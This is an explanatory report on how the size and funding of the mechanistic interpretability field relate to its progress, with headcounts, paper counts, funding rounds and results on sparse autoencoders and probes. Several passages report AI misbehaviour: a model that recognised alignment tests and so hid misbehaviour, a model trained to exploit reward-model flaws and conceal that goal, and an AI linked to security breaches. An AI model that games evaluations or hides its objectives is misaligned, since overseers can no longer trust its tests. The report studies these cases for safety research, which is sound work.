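# How the size and funding of the research community affect progress in mechanistic interpretability

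## What mechanistic interpretability is and how its progress can be measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. The developers of a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude choose its architecture, training data and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numerical weights. The developers mostly cannot say which internal steps led to a given output, such as a contract summary or a rhyming couplet. The field has grown quickly since about 2020, and many people who worry about AI safety want it to grow much further. No study has measured the causal effect of extra researchers or extra funding on the pace of progress, so whether they speed it up, and by how much, is an open question. Answering it requires some idea of what the researchers are looking for and what would count as finding it.

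### One question, traced through a model

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model answers "Austin". It may have memorized the answer to that whole question during training, or it may work in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The output is the same either way, so only examining the model's internal computation can show which method it uses.

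A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The numbers at a given stage are the model's activations, and one slot in the list is, roughly, a neuron. Looking for a single neuron that represents Texas usually fails, because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars.

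The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own pattern across many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as a hypothesis. For example, a made-up layer with two neurons could represent three properties, using the pattern (1, 0) for "Texas", (−0.5, 0.87) for "capital city" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "music". We read off a property by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the property's pattern and adding the results. If the total is below zero, we treat the property as absent.

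- With only "Texas" active, the activations are (1, 0). The "Texas" reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so they count as absent.
- With "Texas" and "capital city" both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Both readings come to about 0.5, and "music" comes to about −1.
- With all three active, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and nobody can read anything.

Two neurons can represent three properties, as long as few of the properties occur at once. The first neuron helps represent all three, so someone who studied it alone would find no clear meaning in its activity.

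A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, like the three patterns above. In a real model nobody knows the patterns in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

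Here h is the list of activations, each φ is a direction in the dictionary, and each α is the strength of that direction on the given text. Training favours a close match to h and nearly all the α being zero. Researchers then read the passages on which a direction is active and give it a label.

A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature first activates a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test this explanation by suppressing the "Texas" feature. If the model is still just as likely to answer "Austin", the explanation is wrong.

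Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the field's name. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier but don't explain how the network gets from those pixels to its output. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Olah's slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, summarise the programme as understanding all the neurons and then the weights that connect them. When he and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and began studying language models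 in 2021, this approach stalled because many neurons responded to several unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later offered a way around that problem.

### The case for more researchers

Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, made the case for expanding the field. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", in which AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems in ignorance of how they work. What he wants first is something like a medical scan, a check that would reliably reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power, among other faults. On the field's current trajectory he "would bet strongly in favor of interpretability reaching this point within 5-10 years", which means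 between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's stated goal comes sooner: to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. (A company's target may well fall years ahead of the date on which its chief executive would bet.)

Because interpretability may not mature in time, Amodei looks for ways to speed it up, mainly by having more researchers join the field. He writes that the latest circuit results have opened many directions that people can pursue in parallel, and that academics and independent researchers can contribute because much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. He also urges rival companies to put more resources into it. In addition, he proposes slowing AI development to let interpretability catch up. Export controls on chips might secure the United States a lead of a year or two, and it could use part of that lead for this purpose.

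Each step in this argument could be false. A hundred newcomers can work without getting in each other's way only if the open directions really are separate, so that they aren't all chasing the same result. People are the bottleneck only if computing power is cheap relative to the need; otherwise, salaries buy less than Amodei supposes. He doesn't estimate how much faster a larger field would move. His "current trajectory" is also ambiguous, because the field was already growing when he wrote, and the 5–10 years may already include some of the growth he calls for. He also has an interest in the answer, since the essay advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and says that the company hopes for a commercial advantage from the research. None of this makes him wrong, but his argument needs evidence from elsewhere.

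### Output and progress

Progress in mechanistic interpretability is a gain in what researchers can reliably explain, predict or change in a model. It differs from output, which is the countable things they produce, such as papers, software and trained dictionaries of features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. By that standard, a dictionary of features counts as progress only when someone uses it to predict or change something.

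Counting papers is the easiest way to follow the field, but its two main errors both exaggerate growth. First, it misses much of the early work because, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Part of the later rise therefore reflects a change of venue. Second, natural language processing researchers, who had studied the insides of language models since about 2016, began to use the label "mechanistic interpretability" once it attracted students and grant money, so papers that would have appeared anyway were counted as new work in the field. Some of these researchers also complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing tools, which adds to output but contributes very little to progress.

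The size of the models studied is a harder measure to inflate. Amodei's history of the field begins with single neurons in image models, including a car detector that responded to wheel detectors in a lower layer. It goes on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial language model in which Anthropic found over 30 million features. But model size doesn't measure how much researchers learned about the model. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour that unfolds over a whole answer remains hard to trace. Explaining one word of an enormous model's output may be worth less than explaining a small model thoroughly. The newest models also keep getting bigger, so the field can fall behind even if it studies larger models every year.

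Ideally, researchers would measure progress by the share of a model's behaviour that they can explain, but nobody has a firm way to calculate it. Amodei compares the 30 million features he cites with perhaps a billion or more concepts in even a small model, which gives 3 per cent or less, but the billion is a guess. A more exact procedure replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much of its ability to predict text remains. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that scored better on this kind of test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the end of 2025, the team admits that it could not tell what a smaller error meant, or how small an error would be small enough. The missing few per cent might be noise, or they might include the piece of reasoning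 that an auditor most needs to see, because rare reasoning hardly affects an average score.

Researchers don't agree on what an explanation has to contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that results rest on human interpretation because the field lacks unified evaluation techniques. Induction heads are one example of the disagreement. These components let a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. Many researchers would call that an explanation of the behaviour. Others, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report, want a complete path from input to output, so they would still ask how the model recognised a repeating pattern and how it got from the earlier "A" to the prediction.

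The DeepMind team responded by choosing practical tasks with a checkable result and trying simpler methods on them too. It had predicted, for instance, that a classifier using a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not. The team says it learned far more from tests like this than from its reconstruction scores. Interpretability produced a checkable gain at Anthropic, whose alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misbehaviour because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that represented this recognition, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better there than the simple subtraction, however, and Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, used the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for grounding research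 in objective tasks.

This measure comes closest to Sharkey and colleagues' definition, but it has faults too. A task is a proxy for the real goal, and researchers who optimise hard for a proxy can achieve little else. The DeepMind essay describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions ("I should lie now"), so it would score very well on the benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Basic science may also prove useful too late for any such test to detect. One reader of the essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not easily have predicted the uses of their theories, and the team acknowledges that its approach might sacrifice some breakthroughs. Interpretability's margin over rival methods can also shrink without any loss of knowledge. If newer models write out their reasoning more readably, simply reading it becomes a stronger rival method.

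### Why growth in people and growth in results prove little together

The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes a field that grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing in the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that the field's growth led to these results.

Results certainly also affect how many people work on a topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that promising SAE results from Anthropic in 2023 "inspired a flurry of followup work". Amodei's essay offers the recent circuit results as a reason to join the field now. The DeepMind team, by contrast, cut back its SAE research after the practical tests went badly. Suppose that one good result in year one draws a hundred newcomers in year two, and that their papers come out in year three. Headcount and the number of papers would rise together whether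 the newcomers had deepened anyone's understanding or had only repeated the original result on other models.

Language models and computing power also improved as the field grew. Models such as GPT-3 became impressive enough to draw many researchers from other areas. More computing power made larger dictionaries practical, and better models took over some of the work, as when Anthropic used an AI system to describe the features its SAEs had found. Amodei remarks that a year before his essay, nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. Staff, chips and models had all improved over that year, so we can't tell from his remark how much each contributed.

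A chart of headcount against results can also understate how useful the average recruit is, because researchers may make the easy discoveries first and then need more people for each later one. Nanda has told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead. He reached that view after years of rapid hiring. Perhaps the extra people achieved little, or perhaps they found the limits of the approach a decade sooner than a handful of researchers would have. Telling these possibilities apart requires a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one input and so lets us estimate its effect. One example would be a large funder stopping its grants for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

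## How many researchers and how much money

Estimating what extra researchers achieve requires a count of researchers, and mechanistic interpretability has no register of them. People do this work at AI companies, start-ups, non-profits and universities, often alongside other research. The figures come from a volunteer's spreadsheet, an interview, a study of conference papers, and announcements by companies and government agencies. They all indicate that the field was small and growing in 2025, but they give very different growth rates. On one estimate, the staff of AI safety organisations grew by about half in two years. Over a similar period, the number of interpretability papers grew nearly eightfold. Discoveries that would look like a good return on 50 per cent more researchers would be disappointing if the number of researchers had grown eightfold.

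### Counting the people

The most detailed headcount is a September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Its author wanted to measure all AI safety research, including interpretability. The author found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked at each. Two people working half-time count as one FTE. The list of technical organisations totals 645 FTEs, including 25 at organisations that had since closed.

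The author put each organisation in a single category. Ten of them are under "Interpretability":

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
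| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |

These total 122 FTEs, or 19 per cent of the technical list, and more than half are at Anthropic or Goodfire.

Because the list gives each organisation only one category, the total of 122 misses some interpretability researchers and includes people who do other work. The list puts Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs under miscellaneous safety research and OpenAI's 15 under language-model safety, so the total excludes interpretability researchers at both, including all of Nanda's team. It also misses most academics, since the only university groups in the interpretability category are Bau's and Tegmark's, with 17 FTEs between them. But it counts all 40 people at Anthropic, whatever they work on, and Goodfire's 29, who probably include people who build and sell its software.

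The post also fits a curve to staff numbers since 2010 and finds that technical AI safety grew by 21 per cent a year, though this rate is less certain than the headcount.

The spreadsheet lists a founding year and one staff figure for each organisation. The author probably calculated the yearly totals from these alone, which would mean counting each organisation at its 2025 size from the year it was founded and ignoring later hiring. For interpretability, this would give 40 FTEs in 2021, when Anthropic had only just started, 65 in 2023, 122 in 2024 and 122 again in 2025, because none of the ten organisations was founded in 2025. Real staff numbers presumably started lower and kept rising, so the true growth rate is probably higher. The author's separate estimates for technical safety, about 300 FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26 per cent a year, although part of that rise may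 come from a more thorough search.

In a comment on the post, an academic who works on technical safety argued that it counts only people at AI safety organisations, and that many more people work on AI safety. The commenter wrote that many researchers do such work full-time without using the label, and that the count probably missed researchers at Chinese institutes. The author agreed that the figure was a proxy, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits their time between safety and other work and so is not counted.

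An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that the post overcounted some broad organisations. The post's separate list of non-technical organisations counts 25 FTEs at the centre, but perhaps a quarter of them work on the governance of very advanced AI. The author replied that these fractions were guesses and offered to lower the centre's. Correcting an error of the same proportion at Anthropic would remove 30 people from the interpretability total. Another reader thought that growth was levelling off in 2025. The author answered that the year wasn't over and that the list couldn't include organisations that hadn't been founded yet.

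In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that the field had "fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people". He gave no method, but he knows the field well, and his figure fits the spreadsheet's 122 once the missing teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and the universities are added. The spreadsheet's figure is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so a doctoral student who spends half the week on interpretability counts as one person in Nanda's figure but only half an FTE in the spreadsheet.

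Nanda also thought that interpretability attracted too many people relative to other safety research. Its problems appeal to technically minded people, and it has better teaching material than newer topics such as AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they have harmful goals. He still wanted more talented people to join the field, because he thought far more AI researchers should work on safety of every kind. A couple of hundred interpretability researchers can therefore be too many if they would otherwise do other safety research, but too few if they would otherwise work elsewhere in AI.

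### Counting the papers

Conference papers can be counted regardless of where their authors work. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers that five large AI conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. They used software to tag each paper with the phrases that best matched its overall meaning, and a fixed vocabulary to merge different wordings of the same topic. Because the conferences themselves grew quickly, the share of all papers tagged with the topic, shown in the last column below, is a better guide to its popularity than the raw count.

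| Year | Papers tagged "mechanistic interpretability" | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of tagged papers rose 7.7-fold in two years, and their share rose 4.7-fold. Even in 2025, only about one paper in 200 carried the tag.

The true number of papers is probably higher, because the count depends on the exact label. Khanbayov and Kurban found about 595 papers in 2025 under the label "reinforcement learning" (a method that trains AI systems through rewards), but about 1,202 when they included its sub-topics. An interpretability paper with the keywords "sparse autoencoders" and "language models" could similarly lack the mechanistic label. The study also leaves out workshops, where new topics often appear first, and work published only on a blog or a company's website.

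The number of these papers grew much faster than any estimate of the number of researchers. If the number of interpretability researchers had grown by 21 per cent a year, it would have been 46 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023. Since there were 7.7 times as many papers, each researcher would have had to become about five times as productive. That is hard to believe, and there are several more ordinary explanations for the growth in papers.

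One possible explanation for the increase is the relabelling that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, though it can't easily explain the whole increase. If researchers had only renamed interpretability papers, the older and broader tag "interpretability" should have become less common. Instead, its yearly count reached 4.4 times its 2022 level by 2025, while the total number of papers at the five conferences rose only 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. Renaming could still explain part of the increase, since a paper can carry both tags and some of the renamed work may have come from other topics.

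The move away from blogs also inflates the increase in papers. Part of the increase may reflect earlier hiring, because someone who joins the field in early 2024 may not have a conference paper until 2025.

Many of the papers probably came from people outside the headcount. A doctoral student who usually works on translation but writes one interpretability paper adds to the paper count but not to the 122 FTEs. If the 100 papers of 2025 had five authors each (a made-up but ordinary number), they would list 500 authors, counting repeats. Some people would appear on several papers, but the number who worked on the topic at some point could still be much larger than 122.

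Researchers may also have become somewhat more productive. Nanda said his most recent trainees had got notably more done than earlier groups. He guessed that language models had sped them up, but acknowledged that the trainees might just be an unusually good group.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. The number of papers would have to triple to reach even 300, and their own test gives reason for caution. They devised a set of signs that a topic is about to take off, such as rapid recent growth at several conferences, and applied it to the data as of 2022. Only 19 of the 71 topics it picked out (27 per cent) went on to triple by 2025, though that was twice the rate for all the topics they tracked. Mechanistic interpretability met a stricter test of recent growth than those 71 topics, so its odds may be better than 27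 per cent.

### Money from companies and investors

AI companies fund their interpretability teams from general research budgets, and the teams' costs are not public. If each of Anthropic's 40 interpretability FTEs cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $40 million a year. The cost per person is a guess, and $500,000 or $2 million would be just as plausible.

Start-ups announce their funding, and Goodfire's has been the most visible. The company builds tools for inspecting and changing the internals of AI models. It raised its first $7 million in a seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to a press release reproduced in 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million from a group that included Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.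 SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates the next and largest round, of $150 million, to 5 February 2026. Investors in that round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

Only part of the $207 million from the three rounds can go to research, because investors will want a return and some of the money has to pay for a product that customers will buy. The April 2025 round, for example, was to support both research and Ember, a platform that gives customers access to a model's internal features. Some of the research also has little to do with AI safety. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes work with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, to extract new biological concepts from a model trained on DNA. A company also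 spends such money over several years. If Goodfire spread the $150 million evenly over three years, it would have $50 million a year for everything it does.

Anthropic invested only $1 million in the 2025 round, or 2 per cent of the total, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026 that draws on The Information. It therefore paid for very little of the research, but its endorsement may have helped to attract other investors. When the company invested, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

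OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026 about buying the startup for $5 billion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The two sides reached no deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders rather than into a research budget, but the offer shows how much one AI company thought a few dozen specialists and their tools might be worth to it.

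Goodfire agreed to send researchers to work inside OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that the researchers would analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and would publish their findings. OpenAI promised its outside assessors access to material such as unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Even a well-funded outside researcher can't study a company's unreleased model without this kind of access, which headcounts and funding totals don't measure.

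### Money from governments and foundations

The largest new American government programme in this area is AI Forge. DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, developed it with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on AI testing. They invited universities to describe their capabilities by 22 June 2026 and received nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* page. A forum of universities, companies and government agencies will choose and fund the projects, and NSF says a non-profit organisation will administer the forum.

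Only part of the programme concerns mechanistic interpretability. DARPA's *AI Forge* report lists 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. One of the interpretability challenges is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, which is mechanistic work. But another is to trace failures without access to the model's internals, and a third concerns how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, so a university could win an interpretability award without studying a model's features or circuits.

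Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. For the first cycle, *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, lists a cap of $1.5 million for a 12-month project, including labour and overheads but not cloud computing. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle across all three research areas. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

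These conditions affect what the money can buy. A university with three strong interpretability groups has to choose between them, and may put forward a robustness project instead. Each award lasts twelve months, so a professor can't use one to promise a new doctoral student several years of funding. The open-source rule helps the field because other researchers can use whatever the projects produce.

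Neither agency has announced a total budget or the number of awards, so any estimate of interpretability's share is guesswork. If one cycle funded ten projects at the $1.5 million cap and a third of the money went to interpretability, the field would receive $5 million. At $150,000 per person per year, including overheads, that would pay for about 33 FTEs, more than a quarter of the 122 in the 2025 headcount. Fewer than 33 researchers would be new to the field, because some would already have been working on interpretability with other funding. In August 2026 the GovSignals page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so the programme had not yet added anyone to the field.

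*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes federal funding for interpretability through DARPA and the NSF. It recommends that the government make interpretability a strategic priority in the 2025 update of its national AI research plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan, the agencies would request money, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. The memo also suggests grants, prizes, tax credits for companies that invest in interpretability, and commitments by federal agencies to be the first buyers of interpretability tools. It recommends that agencies favor more interpretable AI systems when buying for high-stakes uses.

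The memo doesn't specify a sum or estimate how much faster the research would go. It also notes that rewarding companies for interpretability would be difficult in practice, because the government would need some way to rank their efforts and standard measures may be premature. It argues in part that a national research plan should support risky work that companies neglect because it brings no immediate profit. Goodfire's $207 million is evidence that investors do expect some interpretability research to be profitable. DARPA makes the narrower claim that companies neglect problems specific to national security, which Goodfire's success does little to refute.

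Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the British government have also funded interpretability research, and the company Martian has offered a $1 million prize in the field. Such funders often support AI safety in general, so it is hard to tell how much of their money goes to interpretability.

Adding up the announced sums would not give the field's annual budget. Goodfire's $207 million was raised over several years, while the AI Forge figures are funding limits for single projects. Some money would also be counted twice, because Anthropic's $1 million would appear in both Anthropic's spending and Goodfire's funds. The AI companies' own teams may be the largest expense, and the only figure for them is a guess.

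| Figure | What it counts | What it omits or includes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 122 FTEs (2025) | Estimated staff at ten organisations in the "Interpretability" category | Omits teams at DeepMind and OpenAI and most academics; may include staff who do other work |
| 21% growth a year | Technical AI safety staff, 2010–2025 | Not specific to interpretability; probably misses hiring after an organisation's founding |
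| "A couple of hundred people" (July 2025) | Nanda's impression of the field's size | No stated method; doesn't separate full-time from part-time work |
| 13, 27 and 100 papers (2023–2025) | Main-programme papers with the mechanistic tag at five conferences | Omits workshops, blogs and papers with other keywords; may include relabelled work |
| $207 million | Goodfire's three announced investment rounds | Covers product development as well as research, over several years |
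| $1.5 million | Cap on one AI Forge project in the first cycle | Excludes cloud computing; gives no number of awards or interpretability share |

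## What the field produced as it grew

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers in 2020 to a couple of hundred in 2025. The table lists seven of the field's best-known results and the number of authors on each paper. The four results from before 2025 are marked "history", and later models and methods have overtaken them.

| Date | Organisation | Authors | Model studied | Finding | Later correction or doubt |
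|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 (history) | OpenAI | 6 | InceptionV1, an image classifier | Neurons that detect simple shapes feed neurons that detect dog heads and cars | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| November 2022 (history) | Redwood Research and UC Berkeley | 5 | GPT-2 small | 26 components together pick the right name to finish a sentence | The circuit's score depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model |
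| October 2023 (history) | Anthropic | About 25 | A language model with one layer | An SAE splits 512 neurons into over 4,000 features | In a 2026 test on artificial data, SAEs recovered 9% of the true features |
| May 2024 (history) | Anthropic | More than 20 | Claude 3 Sonnet | SAEs find over 30 million features in a commercial model | In a 2025 test on a Google model, a simpler method beat SAEs |
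| March 2025 | Anthropic | More than 25 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs show intermediate steps, such as "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin" | The authors got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | More than 30 | A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective | Three of four teams find the objective | Some teams could find it by searching the training data |
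| July 2026 | Anthropic | 16 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A small set of internal representations holds concepts that the model can put into words and reason with | An outside researcher replicated the core claims but doubts some details |

Five of the seven papers come from Anthropic, and many of the same people worked on several of them, so the table mostly shows the work of one company's team. Author counts are also a poor measure of effort, because a list of 25 can include engineers who spent a few weeks on the software. The table also covers only famous results, so it leaves out projects that failed. Still, the papers with more authors studied larger models, though it is much less clear that their explanations were deeper.

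Arguably the most complete explanation in the table came from five people. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a very small language model from OpenAI, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one word's position to another's. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer the last heads away from "John", and the last heads copy the remaining name. Even this explanation was less solid than it looked, because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the circuit's score for reproducing the model's behaviour changed a lot with the method used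 to switch off the other heads.

Five researchers also published work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a few weeks before Anthropic did. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), studied small open models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* had about 25 authors. Running the method on Claude 3 Sonnet took far more computing power. It also required access to the model's weights, which outsiders didn't have. So a small group could find the method, and a large team mattered most for applying it to a commercial model.

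### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

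The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, and used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

That result is stronger evidence for the value of access than for the value of SAEs. In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team notes that the training data included obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search". A model that had picked up a bad objective by accident would have no such documents in its training data. The DeepMind researchers still thought the game contributed real insights, and it had the advantage of a known right answer, which most interpretability results lack.

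### The rise of sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's test

Many researchers took up SAEs because they hoped SAEs would supply the units of analysis that the rest of the field needed. If an SAE could turn any list of activations into a few readable features, then tracing circuits, finding deception and editing knowledge would all become easier. Early results encouraged this hope, since the method worked on a one-layer model in 2023 and still worked when researchers scaled it up to commercial models.

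In 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. That July it released Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two models in the company's open Gemma 2 series. The SAEs have over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. Nobody could check the method directly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the features an SAE finds.

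In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, reported an indirect test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already be useful for something. They tested SAEs on detecting prompts that ask for something harmful, including those with a jailbreak (text meant to trick the model into complying).

The rival method was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results:

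score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

Here the h are the activations, and labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts determine the weights w and the constant b. An SAE probe works the same way but uses the strengths of a few SAE features instead of the activations. The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts, because it can use every number in the activations. But it might also rely on patterns that occur only by chance in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to do this, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

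They trained on 4,046 prompts and held out 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training prompts. Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a nasty text in capital letters. AUROC, the measure they used, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

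The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted it would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

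The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which let the probe use all the features at once. On familiar prompts, it scored almost as well as the ordinary probe. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope SAEs. At that score, it would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The activations therefore contained information about harmful intent that the SAE's reconstruction had lost.

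There are reasons not to read too much into this result. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would spread it over many features. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. The comparison also left out one contribution from SAEs. In an early version of the test, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and the team noticed this because a question-mark feature was among the best at separating the two groups of prompts. They removed this flaw and others like it from the data, since otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect punctuation.

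Evidence from other groups pointed mostly the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that the SAE probes rarely did better. They could also find flaws in datasets without using SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative method ("we really wanted SAEs to win!"). Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so this is not fully independent confirmation. But other researchers had poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAEs at detecting deception. A group at Anthropic, however, found SAEs slightly better at detecting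 misuse of biology.

Smith and colleagues cut back their work on SAEs because so much research had produced so few successes, not because of any single failure. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and moved their own effort to topics such as comparing models before and after training. They didn't call SAEs useless, and they thought more research on specific faults was worthwhile.

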